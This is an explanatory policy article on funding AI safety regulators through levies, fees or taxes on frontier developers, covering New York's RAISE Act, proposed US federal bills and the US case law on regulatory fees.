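# Funding a National AI Safety Regulator Through Fees on Developers, and Who Ends Up Paying

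## Who oversees AI developers today, and who pays for it

A small number of companies make the most capable artificial intelligence models. Governments have started to set up public bodies to test those models and, in the European Union, to regulate the companies. These bodies need scientists, lawyers and computing power, which taxpayers have mostly paid for so far. Governments could instead charge the AI companies, as many countries already charge banks, drug makers and nuclear plant operators for their own supervision. New York has passed a law that charges AI companies in this way to fund a state AI office. Whether such fees would be a good way to fund a national safety regulator depends on how they affect the regulator and who ends up paying them.

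### From the model to the patient

Suppose a hospital wants software that listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. It buys a subscription from a medical software vendor. The vendor rents access to a large language model from the company that trained it, often through a cloud company that resells access, and pays according to how much text the model reads and writes. Patients, insurers or a public health service pay for the treatment. The chain of payments looks much the same for a bank that wants a customer-service chatbot.

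Each link in the chain is a separate sale with its own contract and price. A charge on the company at the top affects the hospital's budget only if sellers pass it on through two or three sets of prices, and any of them can absorb it instead.

A developer is the company that trains a model, and a frontier developer is one that trains the most capable models. Several US laws and bills define a frontier developer as one that has used more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations to train a model. They often reserve the heavier duties for developers above a revenue or spending threshold, so a startup that trained such a model but had hardly any sales would be a frontier developer with lighter obligations.

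A deployer is a business or public body that uses a developer's model in its own product or work. The hospital and the software vendor are both deployers. Some companies are both developer and deployer. Google, for example, trains the Gemini models and builds them into its own products, where it has no outside business to charge more.

EU and California law define "deploy" differently. In the EU's AI Act, a deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes, and the company that built the system is a "provider". In California's 2025 law on frontier models, the developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, an October 2026 news report on American plans to test models "before deployment", also uses the word for what the developer does. The hospital is therefore a deployer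 under the EU law, but under California's, the developer has already deployed the model before the hospital signs a contract. "Release" is a clearer word for the developer's act, and using it leaves "deployer" for the hospital and the vendor.

### Who can compel a developer, and who can only ask

A regulator has the legal power to demand documents, order changes, take a product off the market or impose a fine. A testing institute measures what models can do and what might go wrong with them, usually using whatever the developers agree to hand over. Of the three well-known public bodies for advanced AI, in the EU, Britain and the United States, only the EU's is a regulator.

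The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Its enforcement powers over the most capable models date from August 2, 2026. Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models would be mandatory from that date (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*). The Croatian news site tportal, drawing on Politico's reporting, says the Commission can also order extra safeguards and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for any developer with revenue above €500 million.

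Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no such powers. It describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that supports research. According to DSIT (2026), it has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major frontier developers. But a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint pointed out that its relationships with developers are voluntary and that it has no policing power. This fits the government's general policy. *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister responsible for AI (Narayan, 2026), described the institute's role as building evidence to inform government decisions. The same answer placed the regulation of the vast majority of AI systems "at the point of use". In the hospital example, existing regulators would therefore focus more on the hospital and its vendor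 than on the developer.

The American body has a less secure position. At the start of 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement science agency in the Commerce Department. Developers cooperate with it voluntarily. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News, found that the center had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the reporter that the administration had recently asked the center's leaders to report informally to a White House office.

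A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte would write the center into law and authorize funding for it. The House science committee advanced the bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorization only permits the spending, so Congress would still have to approve the money in a separate vote.

### What the three bodies cost

| Body | Can it compel developers? | Latest funding | Staff | Source of the money |
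|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | No | £60 million planned for 2026/27; a further £120 million announced in October 2026 | Over 100 technical staff | Taxpayers, through Parliament |
| US CAISSI (formerly CAISI) | No | $10–11 million for fiscal 2026; $28 million requested for fiscal 2027 | Small; no permanent director in November 2026 | Taxpayers, through Congress |
| EU AI Office | Yes, since August 2026 | Part of the Commission's budget | Over 140, of whom over 40 in the AI safety unit | The EU's general budget |

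DSIT (2025) budgeted £66 million for the British institute in 2025/26. It then budgeted £60 million a year to maintain current operations for the following four years, or £240 million over the four years. Press reports tend to give the institute's budget as £66 million a year, which is last year's figure. The column in Mint reports both an annual budget of about £66 million and £240 million from the government in 2025, but the larger number is almost certainly the four-year plan and not a separate grant.

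A flat budget of £60 million a year would buy a little less each year as prices rise, but in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government promised the institute an additional £120 million. If ministers spread it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute would have £100 million a year.

All of this is public money, since DSIT agrees its funding each year with the Treasury and Parliament. DSIT may no longer be the institute's parent department. A September letter from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), is addressed to the AI minister at the Cabinet Office and at a new department that combines business, science and trade. The public would still pay after a reshuffle of ministries, but the institute could compete with different programs for money.

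The American figures are smaller and less settled. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026, including $55 million for AI work, of which $10 million was for the center. These figures come from *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of the House asked the appropriations committees to fund the agency fully. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* quotes the statement that accompanied the grant, which set a minimum for NIST's AI research ("no less than" $55 million) but a maximum for the center ("up to" $10 million).

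NIST's budget staff put the center's current budget slightly higher, at $11.0 million, with a request to raise it to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026 (Gates and Szakal 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The request would more than double the center's budget while cutting NIST's overall budget from $1,184 million to $854 million, excluding local projects that Congress earmarks. The House's draft would give NIST $1,025 million on the same basis. In November the Associated Press story still put the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

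The EU AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Virkkunen's reply to Parliament. A European Commission web page gives a total of "more than 125", which looks like an older count. Press figures for the number of people overseeing the most capable models are slightly lower than the official figure for the safety unit. tportal reports 37, and the Swedish business site Dagens PS reports roughly 35, an estimate from the AI researcher Théophile Touzet. The differences may come from the dates of the counts or from who is counted as working on frontier models. Either way, the group is small for the job, which Dagens PS says probably needs more than 150 people.

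A lack of funding only partly explains that shortage. Dagens PS blames slow hiring largely on the EU's rigid pay levels, which cannot match private AI salaries. The British institute has a milder version of the problem, since many of its staff took a pay cut to join. Fees on developers would increase a regulator's budget without changing its pay scales, so a legislature that wants experts from the industry would also have to change the pay rules.

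### Five ways to pay

All three bodies are funded mainly by appropriations, money that a legislature grants from general revenue. A regulator funded this way doesn't depend on developers for money, but it can't know next year's budget. The American center's request for $28 million depends on a spending bill that is mostly about other things, and the politicians who control the money may also try to influence the center's findings. Some critics quoted by ABC News fear such influence from the center's new ties to the White House, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it more funding.

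A service fee is a charge for one specific act of the regulator, such as reviewing an application. The regulator receives money as work comes in, which would suit a system in which every new model needs approval before release. But much of a safety regulator's work, such as running a testing laboratory or investigating a developer that has failed to report an accident, has no applicant to charge.

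A levy is a recurring charge on all regulated firms to fund the regulator's general work. New York chose a levy, which it calls an assessment. A levy can provide steady income and can grow with the regulator's work. Someone still has to set the total and divide it, which is awkward in frontier AI because there are so few firms. If five developers split the bill equally and one leaves the market, each remaining developer's share rises by a quarter.

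Developers can also pay private assessors directly, as companies pay their auditors. In one version, the government would license the assessors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). The regulator gets test results without building its own laboratory, but it receives no money from this arrangement and still needs enough expertise to tell a good assessment from a poor one. A developer that chooses and pays its assessor may choose a lenient one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the developer Anthropic, has suggested embedding independent evaluators in AI companies. The columnist in Mint welcomed the idea but objected to leaving the choice of evaluator entirely to the companies.

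The remaining option is fines, which can be very large, as the EU's 3% shows, but come only after something has gone wrong, and often after years of litigation. A regulator funded by fines would run short of money if every developer obeyed the law, and it would have a reason to go looking for violations. Paying the fines into the general treasury would remove that incentive, but the regulator would then need another source of income.

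Some contributions from developers fit none of these. The British institute depends on developers voluntarily giving it access to their models, which is worth a good deal but appears in no budget. The Treasury's October package also includes a laboratory for detecting biological threats, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for the use of their models. The laboratory will not supervise either company, but developers are already covering part of a public safety program in kind, without a levy.

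Under any of these arrangements, the firm that is billed may not be the one that bears the cost. Economists call the final division of the burden a charge's incidence, and a legislature cannot determine it by naming a payer. A developer that owes a levy can take it out of profits or raise the price of access to its model. If it raises the price, the software vendor that buys access faces the same choice, and then so does the hospital that buys the software. If the hospital is public, taxpayers may end up paying part of a charge that was meant to spare them.

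## Charges on AI developers: New York's law and the national proposals

New York has enacted a levy on AI developers, and members of Congress have proposed several other ways to charge them. The state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act makes the largest developers pay for the office that oversees them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and she later signed Senate Bill 8828, which makes those changes. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the changes align the law with California's and take effect on January 1, 2027.

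### New York's levy

The levy is in section 1428 of the rewritten law, which appears in full in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. A frontier developer has to pay if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, from any line of business. A retailer with $50 billion in sales that trained one frontier model would have to pay, while a startup with $3 billion from investors but only $200 million in sales would not. The threshold doesn't rise with inflation, so more companies will probably cross it over time. Universities in the state are exempt for their academic research, and so is Empire AI, a research computing consortium.

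From January, a large frontier developer may not develop, release or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share. A model presumably operates in New York if people there can use it, so a developer could avoid the levy only by keeping its models out of one of the country's largest markets. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. The company renews it every two years, or sooner if a model gets a new owner or the information changes materially. The state's DIGIT office opened a portal for filing these statements in November 2026.

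The law places oversight in an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. The department divides the expenses of administering the law among the large developers, "including all direct and indirect costs". The direct costs would include the salaries of staff who review reports of safety incidents, keep the register and, from 2028, write an annual report. Staff also have to read the summaries that large developers must send the office, normally every three months, about the risks from models they use internally. Indirect costs would presumably include part of the department's rent, computers and legal staff.

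The law doesn't require the office to test any models, so the total could be far smaller than the budget of a national testing institute. But the law doesn't cap the total.

Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less don't pay the levy, but they must still publish a report on each new model and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The office must review those incident reports, and large developers pay for this work because the levy covers the cost of administering the whole law. This protects startups, but a large developer's bill could rise because several small competitors had entered the market.

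The law is less clear about whether developers also pay for enforcement in court. The attorney general, who works outside the department that collects the levy, can sue a large developer that hides an incident or breaks its own published safety framework, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

A developer that fails to file, or fails to correct false information, risks a civil penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. Over a year that comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company that has to pay. The daily penalty doesn't apply to late payment. A developer that has filed but hasn't paid instead faces a charge equal to the assessments it owes, which could mean the debt itself or possibly an extra sum of the same size. The ban on operating without paying appears to be a bigger threat, but the only sanctions in section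 1428 for breaking it are these sums of money.

### The missing formula

The department must charge developers in "pro rata shares", but the law doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. Less than a month before the law takes effect, there appears to be no public rule, budget or invoice that clarifies this. The office has the power to adopt a rule.

How the department splits the cost could matter a great deal to a smaller developer. If the office cost $5 million and only two developers paid, one with revenue of $1 billion and the other with $99 billion, an equal split would cost each of them $2.5 million. A split by revenue would cost the smaller one $50,000 and the larger one $4.95 million. The department could also base the split on the number of frontier models, the computing power used to train them, or revenue from New York alone.

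Revenue seems the most likely choice, because the department already needs it to decide who has to pay. However, the law's definition counts affiliates' revenue, so Google's share would reflect its advertising sales as well as its Gemini models. The law also doesn't require disclosure statements to include revenue or any other measure of size, but the office can require more information than the law lists, so it could ask for these figures.

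The billing schedule is also unsettled. Developers renew their statements every two years, but an office with annual expenses would probably want annual payments. It is unclear what a developer owes on January 1 if the department hasn't billed it. The sensible reading is that a developer with a current statement can keep operating until the bill arrives, although the law doesn't say so. For now, a developer that wants to raise its prices to cover the levy has no figure to work from, and neither does a deployer trying to estimate how much of it will be added to next year's subscription.

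### A national regulator that lives on charter fees

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a national AI regulator funded by charter fees. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her National AI Charter Act, which would require every AI company to hold a public charter, as national banks do, and to seek reapproval every ten years. Congress would decide on charters for companies worth $1 billion or more. The regulator, a new National AI Charter Authority, would decide on the rest, oversee compliance and manage federal testing. Jayapal released the proposal as a framework on October 1, 2026, and had not introduced a bill by late November.

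"Charter fees" could mean a service fee that companies pay only when they apply, or a levy they pay every year to keep their charters. With a service fee, the Authority would collect a lot of money from the first wave of applicants and might then collect very little for most of a decade, while it still had testing facilities to run. An annual levy would provide much steadier income. The Authority's continuing work suggests an annual charge, but Broadband Breakfast reports neither a rate nor a schedule.

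The most valuable companies would get their charters from Congress, so a fee for the Authority's own approvals would fall only on companies worth less than $1 billion, which would then be funding the supervision of much richer competitors. Jayapal is unlikely to want that, and a bill could avoid it by charging every charter holder, whether Congress or the Authority approved the charter.

The framework doesn't define "AI company" either. If the term included deployers, the hospital's medical software vendor could owe its own charter fee in addition to any increase in the price of the developer's model. The vendor would pay only the higher price if the term covered just developers.

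### Mostly tax money, with a narrow fee

Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte took a different approach in June 2026 with a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would authorize $100 million per fiscal year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is nine or ten times the current budget of the center, now called CAISSI, and more than three times the administration's request for fiscal 2027. Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

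The draft would add fees from licensing the private assessors known as IVOs. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists IVOs among the terms the draft defines, in the same title as the center. The assessor would pay the license fee first, then try to recover it from the developers that hired it. Any of the fee that reached the hospital would have passed through one more set of prices than a levy on the developer does.

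*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft ran to 269 pages and could have gone to as many as eight House committees. The sponsors therefore split most of it into 11 bills and put the rules on catastrophic risk into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. None of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the FRONTIER Act and shows that the House referred it to committee on July 23. Because the money for the center and the new duties on developers are in separate bills, Congress could pass either without the other.

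The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains a registration system that closely resembles New York's, including the three contacts. A large developer would have to file a statement every year and pay a fee before it could develop, release or operate a frontier model. The fee would cover only the expenses of administering "this subsection", meaning the registration system, whereas New York's levy covers the obligations in "this article", which is the whole law.

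Administering the subsection would take very little work. Officials would have to receive statements from a small number of companies, publish a list of them and chase late payers. If two officials could do that at a full cost of $200,000 each, ten developers would pay $40,000 apiece.

Nearly everything else would need another source of money. The July bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write rules for developers' safety frameworks, license and supervise IVOs, review every incident report from a developer and settle disputes over redactions. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a dangerous model and would have to offer the developer a hearing within weeks. The bill appropriates no money for this work and, unlike the Great American draft, has no license fee for IVOs. Taxpayers would presumably pay for it if Congress voted for the money.

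The bill would also charge a somewhat different group of companies than New York's law does. It counts a developer as large if, over the previous three years combined, it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A laboratory with annual sales of $20 million and annual AI spending of $400 million would pay the federal fee but not New York's levy. A conglomerate with $50 billion in sales that had spent $300 million on its one frontier model would pay in New York but not under the federal bill. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so changes by regulation could not increase the number of companies that pay.

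The federal penalty would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's, and would apply to late payment as well as to missing or false statements. The fee might equal only four days of penalties, so a developer would have little reason to withhold it.

### Paying the assessor instead of the regulator

Under the July FRONTIER Act, developers would probably spend far more on private assessors than on the registration fee. Every large developer would have to hire an independent auditor once a year to check whether it was following its safety framework. A very large developer, with three-year revenue above $5 billion and three-year AI spending of at least $10 billion, would also have to retain an IVO. The IVO would judge whether the framework itself was good enough and report to the developer and the Under Secretary at least every six months.

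This work needs people whom AI companies would also like to hire. If an IVO kept 20 specialists on one developer at a full cost of $400,000 each, it would need $8 million a year before making any profit, which is 200 times the $40,000 registration fee in the earlier example. That $8 million would be roughly half a percent of revenue for the smallest company that would need an IVO, with revenue averaging about $1.7 billion a year. These figures are invented, but the gap between the two charges would be wide under most plausible assumptions.

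The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a safety incident. The developer would presumably pay, so an official with a small budget could get more checking done without asking Congress for money.

No public body would set the fees that IVOs charge. Developers would have to retain an IVO starting a year after the Under Secretary licensed one with room for a client, or later if they had only just reached the threshold. If only one or two IVOs were licensed by then, they could charge high fees, because developers would be breaking the law without one. The sponsors seem to have anticipated this problem, since the bill would require Congress's audit office to report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and the barriers to entering the market. The reports could lead to new legislation but wouldn't cap fees.

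Such payments also raise concerns about influence. The bill bars developers from making an auditor's pay depend on the result of the audit. Its section on IVOs contains no such ban, and the bill leaves the matter to future rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of an IVO's funding sources.

Anthropic has offered Congress a similar arrangement. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's account of the company's confidential draft. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a developer and its models. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on what they found. Evaluators who discovered an imminent risk of the kinds named in the draft would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. So a leading developer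 accepts, at least in principle, that developers can bear the cost of outside checks. This concedes less than accepting a levy would, because a developer can choose its evaluator and negotiate the price.

Frontier developers may be paying for such checks before Congress passes anything. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given them until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. It makes little difference to a deployer whether a developer pays a state office or a private auditor, but private contracts are harder to track. New York will publish a list of registered developers, and a state office's budget can become public, while an auditor's invoice usually stays private.

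### A body modeled on FINRA

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), and Google and others have made similar proposals. FINRA is a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The firms fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it.

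*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts a July 17 Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering a watchdog, modeled on FINRA, that would vet the safety of AI models "with industry input". It isn't clear from this how much of FINRA's model the administration had in mind. Industry input could mean board seats or technical advice, and taxpayers could still fund a body that had either.

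If developers funded such a body, its charge would be a levy, like New York's. But the body's own board would probably propose the budget and the formula, whereas in New York a state department decides both. A private body could also pay market salaries, which would avoid the EU AI Office's hiring problem but increase the total levy.

The comparison with brokers is weaker here because FINRA can spread its costs over thousands of firms, while an AI body might have fewer than ten members paying most of the bill. The law also requires most American brokers to belong to FINRA. Without a similar law, an AI developer that disliked its fees or its inspection could resign, so even an industry-funded body would probably need Congress to make membership mandatory.

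### The December bills

By December 4, 2026, Congress had three newer proposals to consider. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte's formal support. Senator Adam Schiff had put forward the MONITOR Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had written the SAFE AI Act, whose discussion draft came out on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

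Hashim and colleagues compare the bills' powers in some detail but don't discuss how Congress would pay for any of them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the announcement of the SAFE AI Act's outline, includes the sponsors' promise of civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but doesn't mention a levy, a fee or a budget. This is weak evidence about who would pay, because an announcement can omit a clause that a bill contains.

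The designs give some idea of the costs to be covered. Schiff's bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so it could use a service fee. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would both rely on IVOs for evaluations. If developers paid the IVOs, as they would have under the July bill, the government would avoid much of the cost of testing.

The SAFE AI Act would embed government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Ten evaluators in each of six companies, at a full cost of $300,000 each, would cost $18 million a year, excluding computing power. That is more than the federal center's entire current budget. Of the three proposals, this one most directly needs either a large appropriation or a charge on developers. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, which would leave some time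 to set up a billing system.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, so a developer could pay both New York's levy and a federal charge. By contrast, the Great American draft would have "federalized" New York's frontier safety law, according to a document from Trahan's office cited by Roll Call.

The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and bills that haven't passed by then will lapse. Sponsors who still want to pursue them will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, and could change the funding when they do. Beyer said in November that the SAFE AI Act's drafters were still seeking comments on the text.

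### The charges side by side

| Proposal | Legal status in early December 2026 | Who pays | What the charge covers | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act | Law, in effect from January 1, 2027 | Frontier developers with group revenue above $500 million | All direct and indirect costs of administering the law | New York's Department of Financial Services |
| National AI Charter Act | Framework, with no bill as of late November | AI companies, which the framework doesn't define | The charter authority's approvals, compliance work and testing | Unclear |
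| Great American AI Act | June discussion draft, since split up | Taxpayers, plus IVOs through license fees | The federal center, at up to $100 million a year; fees for IVO licensing | Congress, for the tax money |
| July FRONTIER Act: registration fee | Introduced and sent to committee; Trahan has since revised it | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | The registration system only | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
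| July FRONTIER Act: private assessors | As above | Large developers for audits; very large developers for IVOs as well | The assessors' own work | Developer and assessor, by contract |
| Anthropic's draft | Confidential draft, offered to members of Congress | Developers, which may pay evaluators directly | The evaluators' work | Presumably developer and evaluator, by contract |
| FINRA-style body | Idea under consideration in July | Developers, in the industry-funded version | The body's general work | Probably the body itself |
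| Revised FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

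## What makes a charge a regulatory fee, and whether developers should pay it

Lawmakers can call almost any payment a fee, so readers can learn more about how a charge works from what makes a company owe it, what limits the amount, and where the money goes than from its name in a bill.

| Charge | What triggers it | What limits the amount | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service fee | The payer requests or receives a specific act by the regulator | The cost of that act, or its value to the payer | The work of performing it |
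| Levy | The payer belongs to the regulated group | The regulator's total cost of overseeing the group | The regulator's general work |
| Tax | Whatever the legislature chooses, such as income or sales | The rate the legislature sets | Usually the general treasury |
| Fine | The payer breaks a rule | A legal maximum, and often the seriousness of the violation | Usually the general treasury |

A regulatory fee is a charge that reflects the cost of regulating whoever pays it. Service fees and levies qualify, but taxes and fines don't, even if the same companies pay them.

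### Four charges on a developer

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that a regulator approve new frontier models, under a system based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A developer would need permission to train a model above a computing threshold, and the model would have to pass agreed experiments before release. If one review cost the regulator $2 million and the regulator charged the developer that amount, the charge would be a service fee. If the regulator charged $20 million and spent the difference on other things, the extra $18 million would work like a tax on releasing models.

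New York's assessment is a levy. A large developer owes its share because it has a frontier model in the state, even if it requests nothing from the office and has no incidents to report. The assessments can total no more than the cost of administering the law, and the money pays for that work. The same section also sets a fine of $1,000 a day for failing to file a statement, an amount unrelated to what a missing statement costs the office.

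By contrast, a 1% tax on AI revenue, paid into the treasury, would not be tied to the regulator's costs. If developers had $200 billion in AI revenue, the tax would raise $2 billion, 20 times the cost of a $100 million regulator. If revenue halved, so would the receipts, regardless of the regulator's workload. The regulator might not get any of the money. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a tax on the AI sector could provide steady funding for oversight, discourage harmful activity, and redistribute AI's gains and costs. But the funding would be steady only if a law reserved part of the revenue for the regulator, and others want the money for different purposes. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed one-time tax on large AI companies, for example, would go into a public wealth fund.

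A levy that also pays for safety research is harder to classify as a fee or a tax. Research into whether a developer's safeguards can withstand an attack is part of supervising that developer. But university grants for general AI safety research would also help foreign companies and future competitors that pay nothing. The larger the share of the levy spent on such grants, the more it would resemble an earmarked tax. A legislature could limit this problem by specifying in the law which research the levy can fund and capping its share at, say, 10%.

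### Why the label matters in US law

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, so a company that objects to an agency's charge can argue that it is really a tax, which the agency had no right to set. Companies have made this argument several times, with less success over the years.

In *National Cable Television Assn., Inc. v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court limited what a federal agency can charge the companies it regulates. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had estimated that regulating cable television cost it about $1.1 million a year. To recover the whole amount, it charged cable companies 30 cents per subscriber under a 1952 law that lets federal agencies charge for their services. The Court read that law as allowing fees, measured by the value of the service to the recipient, but not taxes. Supervising cable companies partly benefited the public, so the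 FCC couldn't bill the companies for all of the cost. The Court objected even though the charge was only about half a percent of a typical company's subscription revenue. In a companion case, *Federal Power Commission v. New England Power Company*, it added that an agency can charge a fee only to those who apply for its services or receive a specific benefit.

The federal AI center therefore couldn't use the 1952 law to impose a levy for its general work and would need a new law to do so. The 1952 law might let it charge developers for tests they request, but a developer that disliked the price could stop requesting them.

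The Supreme Court's *Skinner, Secretary of Transportation v. Mid-America Pipeline Co* (1989) clarifies what that law has to contain. Congress had told the Secretary of Transportation to recover the cost of two pipeline safety programs from pipeline operators. One operator paid a bill for $53,023.52 under protest and sued, arguing that the charge was a tax and that Congress must give much stricter instructions when it lets an official set a tax. The justices unanimously disagreed. They held that, for taxes and fees alike, Congress only has to give an agency standards clear enough for a court to check whether the agency has followed them.

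The Court easily upheld the pipeline law, which specified who would pay and what the money was for. The Secretary could base each company's share only on pipeline length, volume carried over distance, revenue, or some combination of these. Total charges couldn't exceed 105% of what Congress had appropriated for the programs that year. The Court also said that its 1974 decision requires Congress to state clearly when it wants companies to pay for work that benefits the public.

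The Los Angeles Times headline *Justices Rule User Fees Are Not Taxes, Averting $22-Billion Budget Headache* is misleading. The Court declined to decide whether the pipeline charges were taxes, because the answer made no difference. The case involved only about $9 million in fees, but the Justice Department had seen the lower court's ruling as a threat to user fees in general.

Of the four main cases, the pipeline case is the closest model for an AI levy. Congress could copy the pipeline law's structure but base the charge on a measure of a developer's size instead of miles of pipe. The pipeline charges also covered research and grants to states, so a levy that funded some safety research could survive a similar challenge if Congress wrote that purpose into the law.

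A different part of the Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law. In the Supreme Court case *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024), lenders argued that the Bureau's funding violated this rule. The Bureau regulates consumer lending and draws its money from the earnings of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, without a yearly vote by Congress. Its director decides how much it needs, up to a cap that was about $734 million in fiscal 2022. The justices held, by seven votes to two, that an appropriation need only be a law that names a source of public money and a purpose for spending it. They noted that the first Congress had let the Customs Service and the Post Office fund themselves indefinitely from the money they collected. Congress could therefore let an AI regulator keep and spend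 a levy every year without new approval.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that such a levy doesn't need a numerical cap. The case concerned a fund that telephone companies pay into, which subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The law sets no rate or maximum and requires only that the payments be "sufficient" for the programs. In early 2022 they came to 25.2% of the revenue subject to the charge. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that "sufficient" is a ceiling as well as a floor, so the FCC can't collect far more than the programs need. She added that a numerical cap can be meaningless, since a law could set one at $5 trillion.

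The law creating an AI levy therefore doesn't need to set a cap or a fixed rate, but it does have to define the work the money will pay for. A law that let the regulator collect "enough to administer this act" would probably pass if the act listed the regulator's duties. Letting it collect "enough to make AI safe" would be riskier, because the regulator would decide how much safety to pay for and then bill developers. Even so, a challenge would be unlikely to succeed, since the Court has found only two laws too vague under this test, both in 1935.

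The three dissenters would have required a rate or a cap for taxes but not for fees. They counted the charges that fund bank supervision as fees because those charges cover the cost of regulating the banks. On their view, a levy that paid only for supervising developers would probably be valid without a cap, while one that also funded general research might not be. Adding a cap would be a simple precaution in case the Court later required one.

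The label also affects how a bill gets through Congress. Bills for raising revenue must start in the House, which could be a problem if a Senate bill such as Schiff's MONITOR Act included a general AI tax. A levy that only funded the bill's own program would probably be exempt. But Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass major tax changes by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. The safety rules themselves would probably still need the 60 votes, so Congress could pass an AI tax without creating a regulator.

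All of these cases concern federal charges. A similar challenge to New York's levy would depend mainly on the state's own constitution.

### A private regulator with public powers

The industry-funded body modeled on FINRA faces another constitutional objection. Congress can't give coercive power to an unsupervised private organization. Frazier (2026) applies this rule to AI in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute. If developers needed the body's certificate to release a model, a private organization could stop a company from selling a product that had cost it billions of dollars.

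FINRA ran into this problem when it tried to expel a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, through a fast-track process. Expulsion can put a brokerage firm out of business. In 2024, at an early stage of the case, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably couldn't expel Alpine before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had reviewed the merits.

Collecting the money is less of a problem. A private company owned by an association of telephone carriers runs the fund in the *Consumers' Research* case. It estimates the fund's expenses, adds up the carriers' revenue forecasts and sends out the bills. The Supreme Court accepted this, even though the FCC rarely changed the company's figures, because the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and makes the final decision on the rate. So a private AI body could draft its own budget and work out each developer's share,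 as long as a government agency had to approve both.

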